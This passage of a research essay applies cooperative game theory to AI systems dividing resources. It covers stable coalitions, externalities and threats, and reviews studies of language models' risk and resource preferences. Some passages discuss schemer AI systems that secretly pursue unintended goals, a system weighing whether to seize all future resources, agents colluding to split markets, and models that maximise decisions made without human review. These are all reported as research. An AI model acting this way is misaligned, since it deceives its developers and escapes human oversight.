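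A and B each do best by working with each other, and they don't need C's permission. Yet the Shapley NTU value gives each system ⅓. At equal weights, every pair makes 1 in total and so does the grand coalition, so the rule treats the systems alike. It doesn't account for C's inability to pass any of its 0.7 to a partner. The Nash bargaining solution for all three also gives each system ⅓, because it doesn't depend on what the pairs can achieve. Johannes Treutlein has found a similarly unstable Nash bargain among parties whose goals concern the whole world.

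The equal division (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is not in the core, since A and B can block it by taking ½ each. The only efficient division in the core is (½, ½, 0), which is stable because C can offer A or B only 0.3. With a real currency that moved utility one for one, this would be the same game as three people dividing a dollar by majority vote, which has no stable division. The Shapley NTU value is calculated as if such a currency existed, so it misses the stable division, which exists only because there is no such currency.

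Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*, defended the rule by pointing to the risk that A and B run while coalitions are still forming. Suppose C approaches A first. If A refuses, C can make the same offer to B, and if B accepts, A gets nothing. A might therefore settle for 0.3. On this reading, each system's third is the payoff it can expect before anyone knows which pair will form. Hart (1990) likewise describes a value as an advance estimate of expected payoffs.

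The defence is reasonable when C's partner gets almost ½, because A then loses little by accepting. It is weaker when the partner gets only 0.3. If each pair were equally likely to form, A and B would expect about 0.27 each and C about 0.47, which is the consistent value of this game. For each of the three to expect a third, A and B would have to pair up about 52% of the time, and nothing in the argument implies that figure. A and B would also have good reason to contact each other before answering C, which should be easy for AI systems that can communicate quickly.

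The dispute continued with a reply from Roth (1986), *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and a rejoinder from Aumann (1986) under the same title. Hart (1990) wrote that the truth probably lay somewhere in between. Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper*, had argued that cooperative solution concepts often run into such difficulties and that it is better to model the bargaining directly.

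Roth had criticised Harsanyi's rule as well as Shapley's. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart (1985) worked out the Harsanyi solutions for Roth's examples and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". In the version here, Harsanyi's rule gives A and B 0.4 each and C 0.2. This is closer to what most people would expect and approaches (½, ½, 0) as C's partner gets less and less. But A and B can still block it, since they could have ½ each.

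A real currency wouldn't make these rules safe either. In a transferable-utility game from Ju and Vidal-Puga, the first party can make 6 with either of the others, all three together can also make 6, and no other coalition can make anything. The Shapley value is (4, 1, 1). This gives the first two parties only 5 of the 6 they could make without the third, so they block it. The only division in the core is (6, 0, 0), which few people would call fair.

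The same weights can describe both stable and unstable divisions. In Roth's example, the three utilities sum to 1 at (½, ½, 0), at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and at Harsanyi's division, so a joint successor with equal weights would be indifferent among them. To find the stable one, the systems have to check what each coalition could secure by itself. A successor that nobody could dismantle would stop A and B from leaving after all three had merged, but A and B could still build their own successor first and leave C out.

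## Goals that concern the whole world and not one's own share

So far, each system's utility has mostly depended on the resources it holds. But A wants theorems proved, and a proof found on B's processors serves that goal as well as one found on A's own. B may likewise care about every telescope, whoever builds it, and C about every forest. A system's utility then can't be modeled from its own holdings alone, because it also depends on what the others do with theirs.

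Mistaking a goal about the whole world for one about a system's own share is often harmless. If B and C never spend anything on theorems, A's utility still rises and falls with its own holding, and the earlier results apply. They stop applying when one system's projects help or hinder another's goal, which economists call an *externality*. Helpful effects can let the systems achieve much more together than one would expect from any division of the pool. Harmful ones can leave no stable division, and they also make stability harder to define, since what a coalition gains by leaving depends on what everyone else does next.

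Most writing on the gains is about people with different moral views, so applying it to AI systems assumes that the systems' goals have a similar structure.

### Projects that serve two goals at once

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals in which each person changes the world in a way the other values, instead of giving the other something to keep. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to his cause. Even people with opposed aims can gain from such deals. Two colleagues each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a dispute over gun control. Their donations would cancel out, so they both prefer a deal in which each gives the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

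A could trade with B in the same way, by building a telescope in return for some proofs. But this swap gains them nothing if both goals are linear and the two systems are equally good at both jobs. They then need a project that serves both goals better than splitting the resources would. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this a *hybrid good*. Its example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. For A and B, a hybrid good might be an observatory whose computers search for proofs when the sky is cloudy.

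Martínez Mori and Toriello give an example in which two parties each own one unit of a resource. A unit spent on a party's own project is worth 1 to that party and nothing to the other, while a unit spent on a hybrid project is worth 2/3 to both. If each party spends its unit on its own project, both get 1. If they spend both units on the hybrid, both get 4/3, so the pair would block the plan to work separately.

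The hybrid also bends the utility frontier, which runs from (2, 0) through (4/3, 4/3) to (0, 2). B gains 2 for every 1 that A loses up to (4/3, 4/3), and only ½ after that. The rate changes fourfold, as it did when A and B divided compute and energy, but here there is only one resource and each project's value is linear in it. So when the parties care about how everyone's resources are used, the exchange rate can vary even with a single resource and linear goals.

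If each party values a unit of the hybrid at a fraction h of a unit of its own project, pooling multiplies both utilities by 2h. Pooling therefore helps only if h is more than ½, and it at most doubles their utilities. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) gives this twofold limit for two parties with linear goals. A hundredfold gain would take 100 parties and a project nearly ideal for all of their goals, which, according to the article, probably doesn't exist in most cases.

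The limit assumes that the parties start with equal resources. If A owned 1% of the pool and B the rest, a perfect hybrid would multiply A's utility by 100 and B's by about 1.01. *Convergence and Compromise* gives reason to doubt even modest gains between linear views. If the best use of resources on each view is highly specific, a compromise will probably achieve little more than separate projects would. Similar goals don't necessarily make compromise easier. In the essay's example, two people who value the worship of different gods might find it harder to strike a deal with each other than with an environmentalist.

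### Goods that everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible if the parties share a minor goal. In the main example from Forethought, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of the common good at 1, and doesn't care about other people's simulations. If they all act alone, they fund only simulations, and each gets 1,000. If they all fund the common good, each gets 1 from every galaxy, or a million in total, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own values.

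The gain is the number of parties divided by the ratio of the value each places on its own project to the value it places on the common good. Here that is 1,000,000 / 1,000, or 1,000. With fewer than 1,000 people there would be no gain, and three systems would gain only if each valued the common good more than a third as much as its own project.

The article also considers a version with 10 billion people who have $10,000 each and value the private good 5 billion times as much as the common one. They need basic goods too, which have diminishing returns. Each person acting alone spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on the private good. If they act together, each spends only $100 on basics and puts $9,900 into the common good, because agreeing to contribute one more dollar each adds $10 billion to it.

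None of this helps A, B and C as first described, because they value no outcome in common. Forethought says that parties whose values fully diverge have nothing of this kind to coordinate on. The argument would apply to AI systems that have different main goals but share some weak preference, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. The argument also depends on how the systems respond to prices. Some people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods however much good the money does, and coordination wouldn't change how much they spend.

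A stable agreement would not always fund the most widely shared good, because a smaller group may prefer a less widely shared one. Suppose that 10 billion people own one unit of resources each, and a billion of them belong to one nation. These nationalists value a unit spent on their nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on the universal good at 0.0001. If everyone funds the universal good, each nationalist gets 10 billion × 0.0001, or one million. If the nationalists leave and fund the national good, each gets 1 billion × 0.01, or ten million, so they block the universal plan.

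### What a coalition can count on

The million galaxy owners also have an incentive to free-ride. If one fills a galaxy with simulations while the rest fund the common good, that owner gets 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999, slightly more than by joining in. Binding agreements don't solve this, because nobody has to sign one. Forethought expects superintelligence to make commitments more credible, but finds free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. An owner could even change their own values to stop caring about the common good. Forethought is more optimistic about a government that can tax people to fund shared goods they vote for.

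Whether the incentive makes the plan unstable depends on what the others would do if someone left. Chander and Tulkens, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, study countries whose pollution crosses borders. They point out that we can't define the core in such cases without specifying how parties outside a coalition behave. For the galaxy owners, different assumptions give different answers:

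- *Outsiders carry on as before.* Every owner who funds the common good would gain by stopping. But if nobody funds it, all million would gain by starting together, so no plan is stable.
- *Outsiders split up and each pursues their own goal.* A single leaver gets only 1,000, and a group of 500,000 that leaves can get at most 500,000 each. The plan that gives everyone a million is stable. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) calls the core under this assumption the *gamma-core*.
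- *Outsiders might do anything.* A coalition blocks only if it has a plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. The common plan is again stable, and the set of stable plans is called the *alpha-core*.

Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, credit the definition of the alpha-core to Aumann's 1961 work, which distinguished two meanings of what a coalition "can achieve". The alpha-core uses the stricter meaning, which makes blocking difficult, so it tends to be large. The looser meaning, which lets a coalition reply to what outsiders do, gives the *beta-core*, which is smaller and can easily be empty.

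Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, showed that the alpha-core is non-empty in a broad class of games. *On the core of normal form games with a continuum of players* (2019) lists his conditions. Each party must be able to mix any two of its actions, for instance by dividing its resources between them, and its possible actions must form a closed and bounded set. Small changes in the parties' actions must change utility only slightly. Each party's preferences must also be convex, as in the trading example, but over plans for the whole world rather than only its own holding.

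That last condition is more demanding here than it was for systems that trade. C might accept a desert that A covers entirely with solar panels or leaves alone, but object to one that A covers partly. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis extend Scarf's result to parties that can't rank every pair of plans, so gaps in a system's preferences don't rule out a stable plan here either.

### Cooperation through correlated decisions

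Some agents might cooperate even if they cannot make agreements or communicate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in parts of a vast universe too far apart to affect one another. If two of them reason in similar ways, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. An agent that helps with the other's goal can therefore infer that the other is probably helping with its own. Forethought notes that this removes the incentive to free-ride, because an agent that free-rides should expect similar agents to do the same.

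Treutlein models this with *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In these equilibria, each agent takes only actions that have the highest expected utility given what each action would reveal about the others' actions. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both cooperate in such an equilibrium, although each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. Correlation can therefore support cooperation, but it supports too many outcomes to determine how the agents should divide the gains. Treutlein suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution because it follows from plausible axioms, so each could expect the others to think of it.

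That solution can be unstable with three or more agents. The table gives an example from Treutlein, with the agents renamed A, B and C. Each entry shows the utilities that one agent's actions produce for A, B and C, in that order. An agent can also mix its options.

| Agent | Works for itself | Works for A and B | Works for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
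| B | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| C | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | not possible |

If A, B and C all work for themselves, each gets a utility of 3. In the Nash bargaining solution, A and B spend two thirds of their effort on all three agents and one third on A and B alone, while C works for itself, which gives utilities of about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). But A and B can secure 5 each by working only for the two of them, so they block this division. C gains the most from the agreement and can do little in return, because even giving up its own goal entirely would add only 0.5 to each of the others' utilities.

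The division (5, 5, 3) is stable and leaves C with what it can produce alone. Correlation would support either this division or the Nash solution, so even if the agents expected one another to choose the Nash solution, A and B could have reason to cooperate only with each other.

### When contributions add up separately

Treutlein proves that a stable division always exists if utilities are *additively separable*, which means that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every agent. A goal of building as many telescopes as possible has this form, since the total is the sum of the telescopes that each system builds. A goal of having at least one telescope on every continent is not additively separable, because a telescope in Africa adds nothing if another system has already built one there.

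The proof requires an assumption about how outsiders act when a coalition leaves, and Treutlein chooses one that excludes deliberate threats. Outsiders may form any coalitions they like, but each of these coalitions must follow a plan that is efficient for its own members. For every pair of agents, he finds the least that one would contribute to the other under any such plan. The coalition that leaves can count on at least these contributions from the outsiders.

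He then shows that the game is balanced, so that Scarf's theorem of 1967 applies. The case of three pairs, each with weight ½, shows how this works. Suppose each pair has a plan that gives its two members at least a, b or c, as the case may be. We let every agent spend half its effort on what it would do in one of its pairs and half on what it would do in the other. A then receives three things:

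- half of what A and B produce for A under their plan
- half of what A and C produce for A under theirs
- half of what B and C produce for A when they work without it

In each pair that includes A, A reached the level a from what the pair produced plus the outsider's minimum contribution. The average of these two sums is at least a, and it includes half of B's minimum and half of C's. When B and C work together, they contribute at least those minimums, so A gets at least a in the combined plan. The same argument works for B and C, so all three can reach (a, b, c) together, as balance requires.

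This proof resembles the earlier one for systems that trade what they own, but it averages the agents' actions instead of their holdings. The agents still need no currency. Blocking is even harder under the alpha-core, so the alpha-core is also non-empty under these conditions.

A different assumption about outsiders can undo the result. In another of Treutlein's examples, A and B each pursue a private goal, which produces 5 for themselves and, as a side effect, 5 for C. C produces 5 for itself and nothing for the others. Without cooperation, the utilities are therefore (5, 5, 15). A and B can instead pursue a shared goal, which gives them 8 each and leaves C with only the 5 it produces itself. If they both chose a third option that helps everyone, the utilities would be (6, 6, 17), but A and B would block this outcome because they can get 8 each without C.

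Now suppose every outsider goes back to its private goal whenever a coalition leaves. C can then expect 15 from leaving, because it assumes A and B would stop cooperating. A stable division must give C at least 15, A and B at least 5 each, and at least one of A and B 8 or more. No combination of their options achieves this, so the core is empty.

The division (8, 8, 5) fails only because C expects to get 15 by leaving. That is unrealistic, since A and B have no reason to give up their shared project when C leaves. If C instead expects them to continue, it can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable. Treutlein takes the example as a strong argument against using the ordinary Nash equilibrium as the starting point for bargaining. The example also shows how cooperation between two parties can hurt a third, a possibility that Ord raises for moral trade. Ord thinks such harm is unlikely to outweigh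 the benefits if people with all sorts of views take part, but in this example C has nothing to trade.

### A party that can't escape the harm

Harmful side effects can also leave the core empty when several parties fund goods together. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that a stable plan exists if the parties pool their resources and nobody dislikes any of the goods they might produce. Their proof again averages the coalitions' plans, a step that relies on the goods other coalitions contribute never making a party worse off. This step can fail if a party dislikes one of the goods.

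In their example, three parties, A, B and C, each own one unit of the same resource. Suppose the resource is energy, which they can spend on solar farms or irrigation. A unit spent on solar farms is worth 2/3 to A and to B, but −2/3 to C, because the farms cover desert that C wants to turn into forest. A unit spent on irrigation is worth 1/3 to each party.

If A and B leave with their 2 units and spend both on solar farms, they get 4/3 each. A stable division must therefore give at least one of them 4/3 or more. A and B have the same valuations as each other, so they always get the same amount when all three fund goods together, and both must get at least 4/3. This requires spending at least 1 of the 3 units on solar farms. C then gets at most 0, when 1 unit goes to solar farms and 2 go to irrigation, but it can get 1/3 by leaving and spending its own unit on irrigation. No division satisfies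 both C and the pair, so the core is empty.

This calculation assumes that C no longer loses utility from the solar farms once it has left the coalition. That may be reasonable for a suburb that leaves a city and stops paying for bus lines it doesn't want, but it is much less reasonable for a system that cares about the whole desert. If C leaves and A and B spend their 2 units on solar farms, C's utility is 1/3 − 4/3 = −1.

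With the harm included, consider the plan in which each system simply pursues its own goal. A and B spend their units on solar farms and C spends its unit on irrigation. The utilities are (5/3, 5/3, −1), and no coalition can block this:

- C alone can't do better than −1 while A and B build solar farms.
- A and B already spend everything on the good they value most, and they also benefit from C's irrigation.
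- If C joins A, it can gain only if they build fewer solar farms, while A can gain only if they build more. The same is true of C and B.
- All three together face the same conflict, since they have no energy to spare.

The division remains stable even if a coalition may assume that outsiders will carry on as before, which is normally the assumption that makes stability hardest to achieve. Taking account of the externality therefore restores stability, but C gets 4/3 less than it would if it could escape the harm, and it has no coalition to join.

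The alpha-core contains other divisions that are better for C. One of them spends 1 unit on solar farms and 2 on irrigation, for utilities of (4/3, 4/3, 0). If A and B left and built only solar farms, they would get 5/3 each as long as C kept irrigating. But C could stop, which would leave them with exactly 4/3, so they can't be sure of gaining and can't block the division. C's threat to stop isn't very credible, though, because C also wants irrigation and stopping would lower its own utility from −1 to −4/3.

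Under Treutlein's rule, outsiders must act efficiently for their own coalitions, so A and B can rely on C's irrigation. They can then secure 5/3 each, and (5/3, 5/3, −1) becomes the only stable division. Excluding threats makes C worse off here because C had depended on a threat, while the harm C suffers is only a side effect of what A and B want.

### Stability that rests on threats

Threats can also work against C. Suppose that A and B can spend energy on salting the soil, which is worth nothing to them and −1 per unit to C. If C left, they could salt the soil, leaving C with only 1/3 − 2 = −5/3. Under the alpha-core, C must allow for this, so the core now contains divisions that give C as little as −5/3. In one of them, C spends two thirds of its own energy on solar farms it dislikes, and A and B get about 1.89 each without having to salt anything.

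A and B would be worse off if they carried out the threat. If they spent all their energy on salt, each would get only the 1/3 from C's irrigation, compared with 5/3 from building solar farms. The alpha-core doesn't account for this loss, so a division can be in the alpha-core because one party fears a threat that nobody would carry out. Treutlein's rule excludes salting, since it is inefficient for A and B, and brings C back to −1.

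The coco value rewards threats when parties can pay one another, and bargaining rules can also reward them without payments. In an example from Treutlein, two players would get 3 each by pursuing their own goals and could get 4 each by cooperating. One of them can also lower the other's utility from 3 to −3 by giving up only 1 of its own. If they bargain from this threat, the Nash bargaining solution gives the threatening player 4.75 and the other 2.5, which is less than the 3 the threatened player would have had if both had pursued their own goals.

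This assumes that the threatening player can commit to an action it wouldn't otherwise choose. Treutlein finds it reasonable that rational agents should refuse such coercion, and thinks threats are probably even less relevant when the agents can't communicate. If AI systems can communicate and bind themselves, A and B can guarantee that they will deliver what they promise, but they could also guarantee that they will salt the soil. C could commit to ignoring threats, but if A and B had already committed to carrying theirs out, all three would lose.

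A system that cares about the whole world is especially exposed to threats. If C cared only about its own holding, A and B could hurt it only by taking or damaging that holding. Because C cares about every forest, they can also hurt it by using their own resources to damage forests anywhere. Forethought describes the same problem for people. If Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world is worse than it would have been without her. When a whole group shares values, a threat to do something they all dislike can also be used against all of them at once.

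Some threats may look like ordinary trade. Ord worries that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, A could plan solar farms it didn't need so that C would pay it not to build them. Ord doesn't expect this to make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers made things worse. But C may find it hard to tell whether A really wants a solar farm, especially if it knows little about A's goals.

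The damage threats could do depends on whether anyone carries them out, and on how bad the results are compared with the good the same resources could have done. Forethought argues that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would help, but Forethought is unsure whether parties with different values would agree to one or keep to it. In the example with the salt, A and B would have to give up an advantage they can use without losing anything as long as C gives in.

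## Whether AI systems would value resources without limit

Whether AI systems could compensate one another with resources depends largely on how much an extra unit is worth to a system that already has a great many. The currency view works best if an extra unit is worth the same to a system however many it has, and fails for systems that already have many if extra units eventually become worthless to them.

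Nobody can inspect the final goals of AI systems that don't exist yet. There are arguments about what goals the agents controlling most resources would eventually have, though most of these arguments are about people. There are also measurements of what present language models choose.

### Arguments for linear goals

An agent with several wants will satisfy the easy ones first and use its remaining resources on whichever is hardest to satisfy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the resources of space, most of them will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

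Suppose system C gets a utility of 100√x from spending x units of resources on maintaining itself, and a utility of 1 from each unit it spends on forests. C gains more from spending the next unit on maintenance until it has spent 2,500 units there, and more from forests after that. With 2,000 units it plants no forest, but with a million it spends 99.75% of them on forests. Above 2,500 units, each extra unit adds exactly 1 to C's utility, so its utility rises linearly with resources even though maintenance has diminishing returns.

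This works only if at least one want is linear. If y units of forest gave C a utility of 10√y instead, it would spend about 99% of its resources on maintenance no matter how many it had, and would need four times the resources to double its utility. People may be more like this second version of C. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could earn, and takes this as weak evidence that getting richer doesn't make people spend a larger share on altruism.

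A linear want doesn't have to be altruistic, though. Forethought's examples include wanting 2,000 blissful copies of oneself twice as much as 1,000, wanting ever more galaxies as collector's items, and wanting more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. The last of these would make resources a poor medium of exchange, because a system that gave its rival compute in a trade would also help the rival get ahead.

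Selection might also favor linear goals. Forethought suggests that people with diminishing returns would trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences, who are more willing to take risks. Suppose B, with a utility of √x, owns only a claim to a distant region. There is an even chance that someone else has already settled there, in which case the claim yields nothing. Otherwise it yields 300 units. B values the claim the same as a guaranteed 75 units. A, whose goal is linear, values it at its average yield of 150, so A might buy it for 100. The trade would leave B with 100 units and gain A 50 on average.

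Repeated risks can ruin a system whose utility is linear in resources. Suppose a system can bet any share of its holding each round, with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. A linear system bets everything each round. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its original amount, and otherwise it has nothing. A system with logarithmic utility bets a fifth of its holding each round, so it never loses everything.

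If a thousand linear systems faced separate gambles of this kind, about six would survive, and together they would hold roughly four times as much as a thousand logarithmic systems that started with the same amount. With only three linear systems, there is a 98% chance that all would go broke. Selection for linear goals therefore seems plausible in a large population facing a limited number of risks, but not among a few systems that keep staking everything. If each system could spread its stake over thousands of independent regions, most of the risk would cancel out and cautious systems would accept the same bets.

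Forethought also considers selection for patience. Agents who care as much about the distant future as the present save more, so their share of all resources grows, unless lasting decisions are made too early for saving to matter. This favours patient goals, but those goals don't have to be linear in resources. For example, a system that values x units of resources at √x could still wait a billion years to get them.

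A more theoretical argument from Forethought is that a curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose A's utility is the square root of the number of theorems proved anywhere in the universe. If A could prove 100 theorems and there were no others, the hundredth would add only a twentieth as much as the first. If distant civilisations had already proved a million others, the hundredth would add only about 0.005% less than the first. The argument applies to goals that count what happens everywhere, which are also the goals for which other parties' actions matter. It would fail if A wanted new theorems and the distant civilisations had already proved the same ones.

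Forethought gives a separate argument from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. If the value of adding happy lives doesn't depend on what exists in distant galaxies or the distant past, then, given some technical assumptions, value must be linear in the number of lives at a given level of wellbeing. An AI system would have this reason for linearity only if it held such a moral view. Forethought is very uncertain about the shape of future preferences, even those of humans.

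### Why a system might want only so much

Some proposals for making AI safer involve rewarding AI systems for cooperating. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests offering resources to systems that secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, in return for help with making later systems safe. It describes several goals that would take fairly few resources to satisfy. A system might want a modest level of wellbeing for itself, or care about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. It might even want paperclips but value ten times as many paperclips less than ten times as much.

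Diminishing returns would make such deals much easier, but Redwood Research doesn't think the deals require them. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of seizing all future resources. If it values resources linearly, a reliable promise of 2% is worth twice as much to it as trying to seize everything. If a millionth of those resources would satisfy it completely, a reliable promise of that millionth is worth a hundred times as much as the attempt. If the chance of success were 50%, the linear system would want more than half of everything, while the easily satisfied one would still accept a millionth.

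Redwood Research doesn't estimate how likely each of these possible goals is, but it guesses that many misaligned systems would either care about themselves or be very unsure what they value. A selfish goal could still be linear, as the example of the blissful copies shows.

A limited aim can also create an unlimited demand for resources. Suppose C wants only to keep one forest alive. It could build pumps that cut the chance of losing the forest from 10% to 1%, then more to cut it to 0.1%, and so on. If each step takes the same amount of energy, C will always want more energy, but each step is worth only a tenth as much as the last. C's goal is bounded but can never be fully satisfied. C would make a trivial concession in exchange for a little energy, but almost no amount of energy would persuade it to accept a serious risk to the forest.

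AI systems that act for people might inherit people's diminishing returns to resources. Suppose a system divides m units equally among n people, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. Their total utility is then √(n × m). Adding people raises the total, but for a fixed number of people, doubling the total takes four times the resources.

Developers might also choose how much a system values additional resources. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an openly available model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. If this extended to more general goals, developers could deliberately build systems with diminishing or linear returns to resources. But the model was choosing between investment portfolios, which is very different from deciding how to use the resources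 of a galaxy. Developers also couldn't use the method to control a goal that arises in training without their noticing.

### Linear in how many resources

Resources might not work as a currency even if every system had a linear goal. When A and B divided compute and energy, the exchange rate between their goals varied even though both goals were linear, because each system got more from a different resource.

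Two systems can agree on how much they value more resources in total while needing different mixtures of them. Arguments about the least satiable want or about accepting risk don't address this difference, because they concern only the total. Forethought expects that even in a very advanced society, groups could still differ in which natural resources they want, where and how soon. A linear goal therefore removes only one cause of a varying exchange rate.

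### What present language models choose

The stated preferences of current language models are weak evidence about the final goals of later systems, because a model asked about money or processors has none to use, and developers may train its successors quite differently. The measurements do show whether current models act as if an extra unit of a resource were worth the same however much they already had.

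Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving $10 and receiving a large cloud storage account. The larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers fitted the utility of N units of a good with the curve a × ln(N) + b, which often matched the answers very well. On this curve, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

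Such curves generally rule out a constant exchange rate. If N units of one good are worth 2 ln(N) and N units of another are worth ln(N), then 10 units of the first match 100 of the second, but 100 units of the first match 10,000 of the second. The rate is constant only when both goods have the same coefficient on the logarithm. The goods in this part of the study were lives in different countries and the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, so the curves don't show how a model values compute. The models studied, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now.

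Exchange rates also depend on what a model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes either directly or while writing something such as a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47. This may overstate how unstable the models' own preferences are, since a model writing a Reddit post might choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose.

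A single utility function may not describe a model at all. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those were guesses about someone else's preferences, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines models' own choices and finds circular preferences that no single ranking explains. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The theory would need to treat such a system more like several parties than one.

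Some studies can't test linearity because they assume a particular curve. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a linear formula in which one environmental unit is always worth the same number of material tokens to a model. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) takes the safer approach of comparing many curves, including linear and logarithm-like ones, and interpreting a curve only if it predicts the model's choices well.

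### Gambles over money and processors

Gambles are a more direct test, because a system with linear utility for money is indifferent between a gamble and a guaranteed payment equal to the gamble's average payout. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models gambles with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times the average, and found how large a guaranteed payment had to be before each model preferred it. The table shows roughly how much of the average payout each model would give up for certainty.

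| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B | under 4% | under 4% |

On these gambles, a system with a utility of √x would give up about 7% and one with logarithmic utility about 13%. A system with a utility of −1/x, which rises towards a limit it never reaches, would give up 25%. At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 therefore chose almost as if its utility for money were bounded, while the two smaller models chose almost as if theirs were linear at all stakes. But as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, the test can't distinguish a model that has less use for extra money from one that simply dislikes risk.

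In another test, the models gambled for tokens, and more tokens meant more processor cores for future tasks. When the cores were for the model itself, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious than with tokens alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change. The researchers never stated how many cores a token was worth, so these results don't give a utility curve for compute.

They also asked models to choose between two rules about how many decisions they could make without human review. Claude Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 decisions in every 100 over a gamble that averaged 45. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down even a guaranteed 34 because the gamble had the higher average. So, at least when answering a hypothetical question, some models treat their autonomy as a quantity to maximise and others don't.

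Linear choices may reflect arithmetic more than preference. OpenAI's newer models came closer to risk neutrality in small gambles over tokens, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that they just calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) similarly found that models often treated small lotteries as maths problems. The study tested 54 models and analysed the 29 that were competent and consistent enough, along with 547 people. The models' lottery choices didn't predict how risky their advice was when people described real dilemmas, but their answers to a personality-style survey did.

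The format of the question also affects the answer. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were risk-averse when choosing between portfolios, though to different degrees. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two. The study measured quick reactions, since it required an immediate answer with no reasoning, and it assumed a quadratic utility function.

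The hardest result for the currency view to explain is that promises of preferred outcomes may not motivate models. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that if their work was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a given country. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

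The models could do better work when asked, since the work they produced under instructions to make more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they took some account of the consequences. But none of the promised outcomes was compute or money for the model, and the models may not have believed that the sponsor existed.

### Agents with assigned goals

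Experiments in which AI agents trade could show whether systems compensate one another in practice, but so far researchers have mostly assigned the agents' goals. A goal assigned by prompt is even weaker evidence about later systems' final goals than a stated preference, because the experimenter chose it. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two language-model agents start with different goods, exchange messages, and can make at most one trade. The prompt gives each agent a fixed value for every unit, which makes every goal linear. Without money, the agents may still have no constant exchange rate, just as A and B had none when they divided compute and energy.

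*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review of experiments with groups of agents, describes agents with competing profit goals that quietly colluded to divide markets between them. Stopping the collusion took strict enforcement, and the binding agreements that the theory assumes would also need a means of enforcement. The review also finds that such experiments are small and heavily restricted, often with only two agents and a fixed set of moves. Experiments with two agents can't show the instability that arises when two parties exclude a third.

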